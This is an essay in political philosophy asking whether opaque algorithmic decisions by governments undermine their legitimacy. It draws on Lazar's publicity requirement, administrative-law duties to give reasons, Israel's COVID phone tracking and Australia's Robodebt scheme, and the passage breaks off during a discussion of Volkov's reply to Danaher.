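# Unexplained algorithmic decisions and the legitimacy of public authority

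## Legitimacy, authority, explanation and opacity

Governments use algorithms to help decide who gets welfare or medical care, and to advise courts on whom to hold in jail before trial. Many of these systems produce a score or an order without an explanation, and the official who acts on it may understand it no better than the person it affects. Political philosophers disagree about how this affects the official's right to act. Some hold that power over others is legitimate only if it is open to inspection. Others hold that a public body earns its right to decide by deciding well, in which case a good system might be acceptable even if nobody understands it.

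Suppose the health ministry texts a woman to say that she was near someone with an infectious disease and must stay at home for 14 days. When she calls the ministry, the person who answers can see that the order exists but cannot tell her where or when the contact took place, or what the evidence for it is. This is close to real cases. Some 30,000 Israelis received such orders in a single weekend in 2020, according to The Forward's *Israel employs controversial tracking tool to fight surging COVID*, though at least one of them did learn the hour of the contact.

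### Legitimacy and authority

The term "political legitimacy" is ambiguous, as Buchanan (2002) complained in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, so it needs defining. Authority is the right to decide for others and to give them duties or reasons to act. Legitimacy is an authority's moral standing to exercise its power, and it depends on whether the authority keeps to the limits and procedures that bind it. So the health ministry has authority over the woman if it is the body entitled to order people into isolation. It uses that authority legitimately if it also stays within its powers, treats her like anyone else with the same exposure, and gives her some way to object.

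In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the political philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks what any use of power is for, how it proceeds and who wields it. For Lazar, legitimacy concerns how power is used, and authority concerns who uses it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, adopt the same questions but treat legitimacy as mainly about who wields power, so the word means different things in the two papers.

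A body needs more than obedience to have authority, since a gang can also make people obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a legitimate authority can change what people have reason to do. If a friend advises the woman to stay at home, she weighs the advice against her job and next week's exam. A legitimate order replaces some of those considerations instead of being weighed against them. John Rawls and others start from the use of force, and for them legitimacy mainly has to justify coercion. An isolation order that the police can enforce raises both problems, since it tells the woman what she must do and threatens her if she doesn't.

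Legality is distinct from legitimacy. Israel's phone tracking began in March 2020 under an emergency order. At the end of April the Supreme Court ruled that it had to stop unless parliament authorised it by law, and parliament did so that summer, The Forward reported. Identical messages sent in March and July would therefore have had different legal bases. A statute does bear on legitimacy, because a vote in parliament is one way to settle who may give such orders. But people can still ask whether the statute sets decent limits, which would make no sense if legitimacy and legality were the same.

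Stone and Mittelstadt argue that good results don't make authority legitimate. They imagine a skilled investor whose friend squanders money. The investor would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, but this gives the investor no right to manage them. Similarly, they argue, the accuracy, fairness and efficiency of an automated system don't create a right to exercise power. They grant that a good enough purpose can make it permissible to use power without having a right to it. For example, the apartheid government of South Africa had an overriding reason to enforce the law against murder, but it remained illegitimate when it did so.

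Raz's usual test of authority is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by judging for themselves. The woman already has a reason not to infect anyone. If the ministry's system judges her exposure better than she can, then on this test the ministry has a fair claim to her obedience, whether or not it explains the decision. Accuracy matters far more in Raz's theory than in Stone and Mittelstadt's.

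Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that their rulers are entitled to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, and many social scientists still do. Such beliefs matter because people's willingness to go along with a system depends on them, but they can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that Volkswagen and Enron passed for upright companies until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead people more often, because these systems look objective, are often proprietary, and become less noticeable as people get used to them.

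A single decision, a decision system or a whole government can be legitimate or illegitimate. If a clerk sends the woman an order meant for someone else, that order is illegitimate even if the programme behind it is sound. Similarly, the programme might exceed the ministry's powers without the government losing its general right to rule.

Most philosophers treat legitimacy as all-or-nothing, though a growing minority think it comes in degrees. Brinkmann (2024), in *Degrees of Legitimacy*, argues that nobody in this minority has yet explained convincingly what a higher degree would be. If it meant the right to rule more people, the United States would be more legitimate than Germany just because it has a larger population. If it meant more rights over each person, someone would have to count rights, and any right can be divided into any number of smaller ones. This is a good objection to the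 idea that the right to rule itself comes in degrees, but a government can clearly meet the conditions for having that right to a greater or lesser extent. A ministry that tells the woman the date but not the place has met more of them than a ministry that tells her nothing. In this limited sense, a missing explanation can weaken legitimacy without ending it.

### Explanation, justification and disclosure

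Explaining a decision means giving an audience information that lets it understand how and why the decision was made. Lazar adds that feeling that one understands is not enough, and that an adequate explanation depends on what the audience wants to do and what it can follow. The woman wants to know whether to fight the order. If the ministry told her that her phone was beside a patient's phone for 20 minutes at the bus station on Tuesday, that would help her decide, because she knows whether she was there. The same explanation would be almost useless to an epidemiologist reviewing the programme, who would ask how many such matches turn out to be infections.

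Disclosure is the release of information, whether or not anyone can use it. The ministry could give the woman all of its software's source code and leave her as puzzled as before. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, note that reading code takes some training, and that even training might not be enough to make sense of it.

A justification is an account of why a decision or system is right or permissible under some norm. A decision can be explained without being justified. "A clerk mistyped your number" fully explains the woman's order and also shows that it was wrong. People easily confuse explanation with justification because they often want an explanation in order to judge the decision. Most research on explainable AI has that purpose, according to Zerilli in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. Selbst and Barocas worry that people hear how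 a decision came about, find it sensible or absurd, and mistake that reaction for an assessment of whether the decision was justified.

An explanation can cover one decision or the system that produced it. The place, the time and the phone record would explain the woman's order. To explain the system, the ministry would have to disclose its matching rule, its reasons for choosing that rule, the error rate, and who approved the system. She could read all of that and still not know why she was confined to her home. Lazar thinks the right level depends on the stakes of each decision and on how feasible it is to explain decisions individually. Where single decisions matter little but together matter a lot, as in the ranking of social media posts, he finds it more urgent to explain the system. Two weeks of confinement is a significant stake, so by that reasoning the woman has a fair case for wanting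 the details of her own order.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to an audience that cannot come to understand how it works. In 2016, Jenna Burrell proposed an influential taxonomy of the causes of opacity, which Selbst and Barocas extended. Lazar's version, which also draws on Burrell's, has three causes: secrecy, complexity and inscrutability.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, informs American decisions about detention before trial, but Northpointe, the company that owns it, keeps its workings secret. Firms do this to protect an investment, and they may also fear that people who know the rules will game them. Selbst and Barocas observe that such secrecy is not peculiar to computers, since an official can also keep the basis of a decision in a locked filing cabinet. In the woman's case, the ministry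 might know the place but withhold it to protect the patient's privacy.

An algorithmic system can remain opaque because of its complexity even when nothing about it is secret. The British government ran a trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built on ChatGPT that answers the public's questions about government services. If it gives someone a wrong answer about a benefit, the error could come from any of several parts of a system that no single person can grasp as a whole. For the model behind ChatGPT, Lazar lists the training data, the first round of training, the later rounds that refine the model's behaviour, and the layers of filtering and moderation around the finished product.

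Inscrutability depends on how a computer gets its rule. In the older kind of program, a person writes the rule. For example, Israel's security agency tracked the virus by searching the previous two weeks of data for phones that had been within two metres of a patient for more than 15 minutes, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021). Anyone can read that rule, apply it with pencil and paper, and argue that the threshold should be ten minutes or one metre.

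Nobody writes the rule that a learned model follows. Programmers might give the computer records of a million past contacts, a note of who later fell ill, and a procedure for adjusting a long list of numbers until the model's predictions fit what happened. The finished model can pick up patterns that no epidemiologist would have thought of, but nobody decided what each number should stand for.

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot practically inspect them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person could run the model in her head, starting from the inputs and working out what the output will be. They name four mathematical properties that affect this:

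- In a linear model, each extra minute of contact changes the woman's risk score by the same amount.
- In a monotonic model, extra minutes may count for more or less, but they always push the score in the same direction.
- In a continuous model there are no sudden jumps, so 15 minutes and 16 minutes give nearly the same score.
- Dimensionality is the number of variables that the model considers. People can picture two or three at once, and learned models often have far more.

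The hand-written Israeli rule fails the continuity test, since its output changes from "no order" to "order" at the fifteenth minute. It is still easy to follow because it has only one jump and everyone can see where it is. A learned model may have many such jumps, in places nobody has examined.

A deep neural network trained on images learns its own features for telling things apart, and some of those features have no equivalent in human thought. Police who use such a network for facial recognition could publish every number in it and still have no way to put into words why it matched a suspect to a photograph. Some learned models are less opaque. Selbst and Barocas point out that models for decisions such as credit mostly use features that experts chose, like length of employment, so people can at least name the features.

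A rule can also be short and readable yet make no sense to anyone. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive, and they quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined police picking out likely troublemakers in a park by their hairstyles or by how far apart they walk. Suppose the ministry told the woman that it isolated her because she charges her phone after midnight and recently changed her bus route, and that people who do both are infected unusually often. She could check that the rule fits her, but she would have no explanation of how those facts relate to the disease, and so no obvious way to judge whether the ministry ought to act on them.

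Selbst and Barocas doubt that allowing models to use only causes, and not mere correlations, would help much, because careful experiments also reveal causes that are complicated and strange. They propose looking outside the model, at the choices people made while building it and the alternatives they rejected.

### Three claims about unexplained decisions

People who object to the woman's treatment could mean at least three things, and it takes different evidence to support each of them.

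They could mean that the missing explanation makes the order illegitimate. For Lazar, a legitimate procedure lets a person facing an adverse decision see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. If he is right, the ministry failed to meet a condition of its own legitimacy when it could not answer her, whether or not she was infected. This is a claim about what public bodies owe people, so no survey or accuracy test can establish it. Its defenders have to argue that explanation is required, and its opponents have to show that something else, perhaps a good track record or a right of appeal, can replace it.

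A weaker claim is that nobody can check whether an unexplained order is legitimate. The woman's order may be entirely proper, but she cannot tell. In one case of suspected abuse, Israeli police arrested a health ministry contractor on suspicion of using official text messages to send his former partner into quarantine four times on false grounds. All Israel News reported that the case came to light only because the former partner's repeated appeals raised suspicion. Concluding that an order is illegitimate because nobody can check it requires a further premise. Lazar supplies one, which he calls the publicity requirement: members of a political community must be able to determine whether power over them is legitimate and has proper authority behind it.

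The claim that unexplained decisions make people distrust the authority concerns perceived legitimacy and can be tested empirically. The Israeli Association of Public Health Physicians made a version of this claim in the first days of the tracking programme, saying that a lack of transparency had hurt public trust, according to Michigan Public's *Israel Begins Tracking And Texting Those Possibly Exposed To The Coronavirus* (2020). Israel Hayom later described little outcry at that stage from ordinary Israelis, who had great faith in their security services. Complaints grew over the following months, as tens of thousands of people were caught up in the tracking and many insisted that the data was wrong. So people can trust an authority that tells them very little, at least for a while, and evidence that they trust it does not show that it deserves their trust.

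## Why public officials are expected to give reasons

Officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before they used algorithms to help make them. In the United States, the duty comes mainly from the constitutional guarantee of due process and from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes it in the right to good administration. An official who gives a reason explains why she decided as she did and claims that this justifies the decision.

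Lawyers and philosophers disagree about the purpose of giving reasons. The disagreement matters for algorithmic decisions because a substitute for reasons that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

### What reasons are for

Having to write down reasons can improve the decision itself. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, compares this to showing your work in mathematics. Explaining your reasoning exposes its gaps and inconsistencies, especially if you expect outsiders to read it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case about welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that officials must base their decisions only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and should briefly state their reasons to show that they have done so. Jerry Mashaw (2007) writes in *Reasoned Administration* that without such a statement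 the hearing could be a charade.

One objection is that people often decide first and look for reasons later. Frederick Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, says that many judges probably work this way, sensing the right outcome and then finding legal support for it. But judges also talk about judgments that "will not write", and a judge who finds no support for an outcome presumably has to reconsider it. So having to find reasons afterwards can still prevent some indefensible decisions, though those reasons are poor evidence of why the official made the decision.

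Reasons also let other people check a decision. In the *Heylens* case of 1987, about a football trainer's right to work in another member state, the European Court of Justice held that people need to know the reasons for a refusal to judge whether going to court is worthwhile. The court also needs those reasons to review whether the refusal was lawful. It helps if officials give their reasons when they make the decision. In *Overton Park* (1971), the US transport secretary had approved a highway route through a park without saying why, and gave reasons only once the case was in court. The Supreme Court called these rationalisations after the fact and sent the case back for a proper inquiry, with officials testifying if necessary.

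Judges usually know less about the subject than the agency does, so they tend to examine its reasoning and leave the policy choice alone. For example, in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a decision to scrap a car safety rule because the agency had not discussed amending the rule instead. Mashaw notes that this apparently modest approach can seriously slow regulation, since courts can always ask for more reasons.

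People who have to live under a rule need to know what it is. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) describes a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. For instance, he keeps his rules secret, words them so that nobody understands them, or announces one rule and enforces another. Fuller was writing about rules, not single decisions, but if a rule is unpublished, the reason for a decision may be all a person learns of the rule. If the health ministry tells the woman with the isolation order that it confines anyone who spends more than 15 minutes within two metres of a patient, she knows to keep her distance from other passengers on the bus.

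Schauer explains that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports, so a reason for one decision can guide many people. If an official refuses a grant because the application was late, she implies that she would refuse other late applications too, and the next applicant can hold her to this. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise.

Courts sometimes break such promises. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to allow enforcement of racial restrictions in property deeds, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. In later cases the Court was unwilling to apply this reasoning to every will, contract or trespass claim with a racial motive. Schauer thinks the fear of such commitments sometimes justifies saying little, because nobody can foresee every case a broad reason will cover. A health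 ministry in the first weeks of an epidemic has this problem, since it may need a different threshold next month.

Mashaw thinks these practical benefits leave out the main point. If reasons are only a means to accurate decisions and effective appeals, people have a right to them only when those benefits justify the effort of providing them. The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the leading American case on due process, is roughly consistent with this view. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Under this test, making a system more accurate weakens the case for explaining its decisions.

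Mashaw argues that an authority that coerces someone without giving reasons treats her as "a mere object of the law" instead of a person who can think for herself. He draws on the philosopher John Gardner, who argued that rational beings need reasons for their actions to make sense of their own lives. But Gardner's argument is about a person's reasons for her own actions, so Mashaw also needs the premise that making someone act on another's undisclosed reasons wrongs her. This premise is plausible when the state orders her to stay at home for two weeks, but much less so when it refuses her a fishing licence.

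If Mashaw is right, the state owes people reasons even when they have no right to a hearing or an appeal. Justice Thurgood Marshall took a similar view in 1972, dissenting in a case about a college teacher whose contract a state university had not renewed. He rejected the complaint that this would burden the government, writing that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", though in a mass programme it clearly can be. Mashaw points to a compromise in the EU's code of good administrative behaviour, which lets officials who decide many similar cases send everyone a standard statement of reasons but requires them to give a detailed one to anyone who asks.

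Officials also have a selfish motive for giving reasons, since people may cooperate more and complain less if they understand a decision. Mashaw makes a more ambitious argument about acceptance. Administrators are unelected and statutes leave them a lot of discretion, so they can't defend their choices just by pointing to an election. Following Max Weber, Mashaw says that their legitimacy rests mainly on belief in their specialised knowledge, and that their reasons are the only evidence they have used it. This argument doesn't distinguish legitimacy from perceived legitimacy. A made-up reason may win people over as well as a true one, so an agency that cared only about acceptance would have little motive to tell the truth.

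### Decisions without reasons

Juries convict people of murder without explaining why. Schauer says this is partly because twelve people would struggle to agree on one set of reasons. The theory of the jury, like that of the secret ballot, also normally rules out asking why its members decided as they did. But other parts of the trial largely serve the purposes that reasons would. The prosecution has to state the charge and present its evidence in front of the defendant, the judge tells the jury what the law is, and a higher court can review the trial for errors. Unlike the woman under the isolation order, the defendant knows what the evidence against him is, even though he doesn't know which witness the jury believed.

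Judges also rule on objections during a trial with a single word, and the US Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases a year without giving reasons. The excuse is a lack of time, because trials would stall if judges explained every ruling. The Supreme Court's refusal at least leaves in place the decision of a lower court, which has often given its own reasons.

When a popular school draws lots for its last places, no child wins for a reason, so the parents of a child who loses out can't reasonably ask why another child deserved to win. They can ask why the school used a lottery and whether the draw was fair, and the school can answer by publishing its policy and holding the draw in public. A lottery is a poor analogy for defending an inscrutable model, because a lottery gives everyone the same chance by ignoring everything about them, while a model's output depends on facts about the person.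 That person has an interest in knowing which facts the model used and whether they are true.

A fine from a red-light camera seems close to an unexplained algorithmic decision, but it does come with a very short reason. Drivers know the rule, and the video supplies the one fact needed to apply it. A driver can look at the video and object that the car isn't hers. Frank Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that demanding a full explanation of such a fine would be unreasonable, because a simple description of what the video shows is enough.

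Pasquale makes a similar allowance for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as an online application for a sport fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person without much delay. He thinks such cases are relatively rare and that most administrative decisions need a rationale when they are made. In many of them, he wants a person to work out the rationale, not just sign what a language model drafted.

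### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was nearly as simple as a red-light camera, but the people it accused had no evidence like the camera's video to check. It began in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on income averaging, a calculation that anyone could do on paper. The government took the pay an employer had reported for a period and divided it evenly among the fortnights, according to the official inquiry, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It then based the debt on the difference between this average and what the person had reported while on benefits, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explained in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

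Suppose someone earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the whole year, and averaging spreads that amount over all 26 fortnights.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
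| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |

The total for the year is correct, but she now appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose, using invented rates, that the full benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100. With earnings of 1,000 dollars she would be entitled to only 150 dollars, so the government seems to have overpaid her by 450 dollars a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of 5,850 dollars, although she owes nothing.

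Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Assuming steady earnings is particularly bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

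The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. The government had raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongfully recovered over 750 million dollars from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The scheme was supposed to save money but cost the government about 565 million dollars, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

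Amy Schneider writes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the letters people received did not say why or how the debt had arisen, and that some had no phone number. If the letter had said, "We have assumed that you earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight when you were on benefits," the woman in the example would have known immediately that this was false. Given only a total, she would have had to work out the method herself, and perhaps search for payslips from years before.

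The same sentence would have given a lawyer a rule to compare with the Social Security Act. It would also have cast doubt on the debts of everyone else with uneven earnings, as Schauer's point about generality implies. Robodebt worked by simple division, so explaining it required no technical advance. It was opaque to these people because the government didn't tell them how it worked.

Ministers did not get a proper explanation either. The proposal to cabinet, which the commission found misleading, did not disclose that the departments intended to use averaging to determine entitlement or that there were legal obstacles to doing so, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. Strandburg argues that officials need explanations from one another so that those who set a policy's goals can tell whether the people writing the detailed rules have kept to them. The commission's preface, which Self-Employed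 Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

Better letters might not have stopped the scheme, and they wouldn't have made it lawful. A stated reason can expose an unlawful rule, but someone still has to be able to enforce the law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but the government continued to raise debts based on averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, according to a statement by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based on averaging.

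The commission's recommendations reflect both needs. Its *Report* (2023) asks for a clear path to review wherever the government automates decisions, a plain-language account of how the process works, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. It also asks the country's new administrative review body to publish first-instance social security rulings that contain significant conclusions of law. Otherwise the reasons in a successful appeal may help only the person who brought it. Schneider found that debt notices in 2023 still did not clearly explain where a debt came from.

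## The argument that power must be open to public checking

Robodebt was unlawful as well as unexplained. Lazar considers a different case, in which a government uses its power properly but nobody outside it can tell. He argues that such a government isn't legitimate, because legitimacy requires that the public be able to check how power is used.

By power he means the ability to shape other people's prospects, choices or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

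1. Power over people conflicts with their freedom, their equality and their ability to govern themselves. To resolve this conflict, those who govern must follow proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to govern (authority).
2. Those who govern meet these two standards only if members of the political community can determine that they do. This is the publicity requirement.
3. People can determine this only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions or their decision systems.
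4. Secrecy, complexity and inscrutability make computational systems harder to explain.
5. So opacity undermines the legitimacy and authority of those who govern through such systems.

In the first premise, freedom means protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. The woman with the isolation order is less free if the health ministry could easily confine her by mistake. She is also not the ministry's equal, since it gives the orders. And she and her fellow citizens don't govern themselves if the ministry does as it likes. Stopping an epidemic might be important enough to outweigh these objections, but it wouldn't answer them. Limits on the ministry's power come closer to answering them, because citizens have some power over the ministry in return if they set the limits and can replace officials who ignore them. Democratic authorisation helps for the same reason.

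Anyone who thinks competence alone gives a right to rule will reject this premise, but most democrats could accept it. The second premise is much more controversial. Lazar supports it with two imagined cases and an analogy with consent.

### The secret state, the litter constables and consent

Lazar considers a state that always uses its power for good purposes, but whose citizens can't possibly find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to rule. He thinks it is almost true by definition that this state is neither legitimate nor properly authorised.

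Much of this follows from accountability alone. He counts a government as legitimate only if people can challenge its decisions and eventually replace its leaders, which they can't do if they know nothing about how it decides. Someone who rejects the publicity requirement could therefore agree that the secret state is illegitimate, and add that people need only enough information to hold officials to account.

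Lazar also gives an argument that doesn't depend on accountability. He says social relations consist partly of how the participants understand them, so if you can't tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they aren't. This seems too strong. An employee whose colleagues' salaries are secret can't tell whether her employer pays her the same as them, but it may well do so. Her complaint is that the employer doesn't treat her as someone who deserves an answer, and in that respect secrecy damages equality even if her pay is equal.

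The secret state is also an extreme case. The woman under the isolation order can read the statute, name the minister and vote against the government, even though she can't learn why her phone triggered the order.

In the other case, a town decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. If he had authority, his order would give you a reason to obey. But he can't show that he has it, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

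One could say instead that the constable has authority and you have an excellent excuse for ignoring him. A plain-clothes police officer who has left her badge at home is still a police officer, although nobody would blame a stranger for refusing to obey her. Unlike the constable, she can be looked up by someone at the station. The constable would be in much the same position as her if the town had kept a list of its constables, even in a locked office. So the case shows that there must be a record somebody can consult, and perhaps no more.

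The argument also concerns who gives an order rather than why. A constable with a valid badge might have no explanation for singling someone out. The woman can already call the ministry to confirm that her order is genuine, a check the constables cannot offer. Her complaint is that she was given no reasons, so she needs a different argument.

Lazar says that the constables' authority consists partly in your knowing, or reasonably believing, that they have it. This can easily be mistaken for a claim about perceived legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which draws on him and on the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari, warns that people without access to reasons, or to credible substitutes, cannot form "the beliefs that confer rightful authority". But a convincing fake badge would produce the same beliefs as a real one, and the publicity requirement is about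 whether people could find out if the authority is real.

Authorisation is like consent in that both make it permissible to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Consent may not count if the person doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and Lazar thinks the same is true when a public authorises power that it can't see. But people can knowingly agree to go without some information. Patients in a blinded drug trial don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and their consent is valid because they understand the trial's purpose, risks and rules. A parliament might similarly authorise a tracking system whose individual matches nobody can explain, as long as it knew the system's purpose and error rate.

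According to Lazar, consent must also be public. If you lend someone your car while you are abroad and tell nobody else, your neighbour has good reason, from his point of view, to stop the driver, even though the driver isn't a thief. Like the case of the constables, this shows that outsiders need evidence of permission, but it doesn't show that secret permission is invalid.

His remaining point is more convincing. People can withdraw their consent, but they don't know when to do so if they can't see how officials use their power. Even a blinded trial needs a safeguard against this problem, so an independent committee typically reviews the hidden results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people.

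### What the public must be able to find out

Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations first of all to the political community, because it authorises their power. Most people who write about this subject think that officials owe them mainly to the person affected by a decision. Suppose that an official with no power to issue isolation orders sends one to a man who really is infectious. The man may have no valid complaint, since he ought to stay at home anyway, but everyone else has one, because the public never gave the official that power.

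On Lazar's account, a ministry must be able to explain its decisions if the public asks, but it needn't attach an explanation to every order. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen who makes some effort. Lazar concentrates on whole decision systems, which he thinks matter most for the legitimacy of power in general, so a ministry could meet much of what his argument requires without telling the woman where she met the patient. He thinks his argument is compatible with an individual right to explanation, which the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends on other grounds.

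The public first needs to know which rules a system applies, and whether programmers changed them to make them easier to automate, as in Lazar's example of Robodebt's income averaging. People also need to know what evidence the system uses. Criminal courts exclude some relevant evidence, and Lazar thinks public authorities should likewise exclude some data. For instance, a person's browsing history shouldn't affect their credit rating, and a company shouldn't train a facial recognition model on photographs it took illicitly from the internet, as he says Clearview AI did.

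An explanation should also show whether the system treats like cases alike. One test is to change a feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as a person's race, while keeping everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. Lazar admits that this test is limited, because a model can infer race from other data, and because race is so closely tied to the rest of a person's social identity that changing it alone may make no sense.

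Because freedom includes protection from risk, it isn't enough for a system to get the right answer by luck. Lazar wants to know whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the decision, and whether the engineers chose arbitrarily between models that perform equally well but treat particular people differently. Suppose two models each detect 90 per cent of infections, but only one would have confined the woman. If an engineer picked that one because it ran slightly faster, she is confined to her home for a reason that has nothing to do with her health. She could discover this only if someone told her about the other model, because she couldn't infer it from the chosen model's accuracy or even from a complete account of how it works.

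The public also needs to know which people caused the outcome and who gave them the power to do it. Lazar asks for an audit trail that leads from each decision back to the public. The trail often breaks when a government hires a contractor, because turning a law into software involves choices that nobody authorised the contractor to make. *The contractual vacuum*, an article about how public bodies buy AI, describes the legal side of this problem. Administrative law assumes that the public body has the records and reasons a court would need to review its decision. When the body buys an AI system, much of this material ends up with the supplier, while the body remains formally responsible. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* notes that privatisation arguably detaches decisions from the public too, even when no algorithm is involved.

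Finally, officials act in the public's name, so Lazar thinks that the public should have some access to their reasons. He imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do very well, but is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. He thinks that a community relying on models that even scientists can't understand is in a similar position. The comparison is a little unfair, because a community could have good grounds for trusting a well-tested model, just as a diabetic who doesn't understand the biochemistry has good grounds for trusting her doctor's advice.

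Almost none of this requires anyone to explain what the millions of numbers inside a learned model do, and Lazar says such technical explanations aren't essential. Engineers can test how fragile a model is by changing its inputs, and a ministry can publish its data sources and contracts. The difficult requirement is that the system should respond to features that matter for the decision. There may be no complete answer to whether an inscrutable model does this, and Lazar asks only that governments use models whose reasons people can identify "where possible". His argument is therefore mainly against secrecy and poor record-keeping. It also counts against inscrutable models, but much less than premise 4 implies.

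### Reasons that people can follow

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari start from the people who have to obey public decisions rather than the public that authorises them. They say that a public decision must rest on reasons that connect it to democratically made law and the facts of the case, and that the person affected and other interested parties must have access to those reasons. They build on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who argues that people have an interest in seeing that institutions treat them as equals, as well as in being treated that way, because people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misjudge one another's interests.

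Beckman and colleagues hold a more demanding view than Lazar's, since it concerns the reasons for particular decisions. They doubt that a learned model can supply such reasons, even if people can inspect its workings. The police can fine a driver because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and people who drive sports cars tend to speed. Beckman and colleagues think a model that sorts people by their similarity to earlier cases gives reasons of the second kind.

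This is persuasive for punishment, which depends on what someone did, but less so for isolation orders, which always depend on what might happen. Even the rule about spending 15 minutes within two metres of a patient selects people because they resemble others who fell ill, and most of the people it confines may turn out to be healthy. If statistical reasons were illegitimate in themselves, hardly any quarantine could be legitimate. The ministry can more plausibly say that the statistics it uses must have some understandable connection to catching the disease.

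Beckman and colleagues ultimately accept a more lenient condition. They allow public bodies to use opaque models if the institutions around the models are public and give reasons. The decision to introduce the model must be open and reasoned, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use such models. This is close to the case of the parliament that knowingly authorises unexplained matches. But a human judge can do little with the woman's appeal if the only evidence is the model's output.

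Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues more broadly that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. "Algocracy" is his neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He separates the worry that such systems secretly collect our data, which concerns privacy, from the worry that they work in ways nobody can understand, which concerns legitimacy.

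Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to stock warehouses by putting similar things together, so that anyone could find the books. Amazon's software instead gives each item a barcode and sends it to whatever shelf has space. The workers know that this is efficient, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that government will gradually become like this, as officials adopt one useful system after another until nobody can understand how the whole works.

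Danaher considers the reply that a rough idea of the system is enough, so that taxpayers, for example, might need to know only that the revenue agency's software picks out likely tax evaders. He disagrees, because respecting people as moral equals means letting them examine and criticise the factors that the software uses. He doesn't require a very detailed understanding, but he doesn't say how much detail is enough. Lazar has a better answer, since he thinks people need to understand just enough to check the procedure and the authority behind it.

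The requirement that people take part is also hard to apply to individual decisions. Taxpayers have never taken part in a human inspector's choice of whom to audit. The requirement makes more sense when applied to the political system as a whole, but then one opaque program won't necessarily violate it. Danaher judges procedures partly by their results. He thinks algorithms may catch more tax evaders and might be less biased than officials. He therefore weighs the loss of comprehension against these gains and doesn't recommend abandoning the systems.

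### Whether the same standards apply to algorithms

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher oversimplifies. Volkov argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. For example, the woman's order would be illegitimate because she couldn't appeal effectively, and her ignorance would matter only because it caused this.

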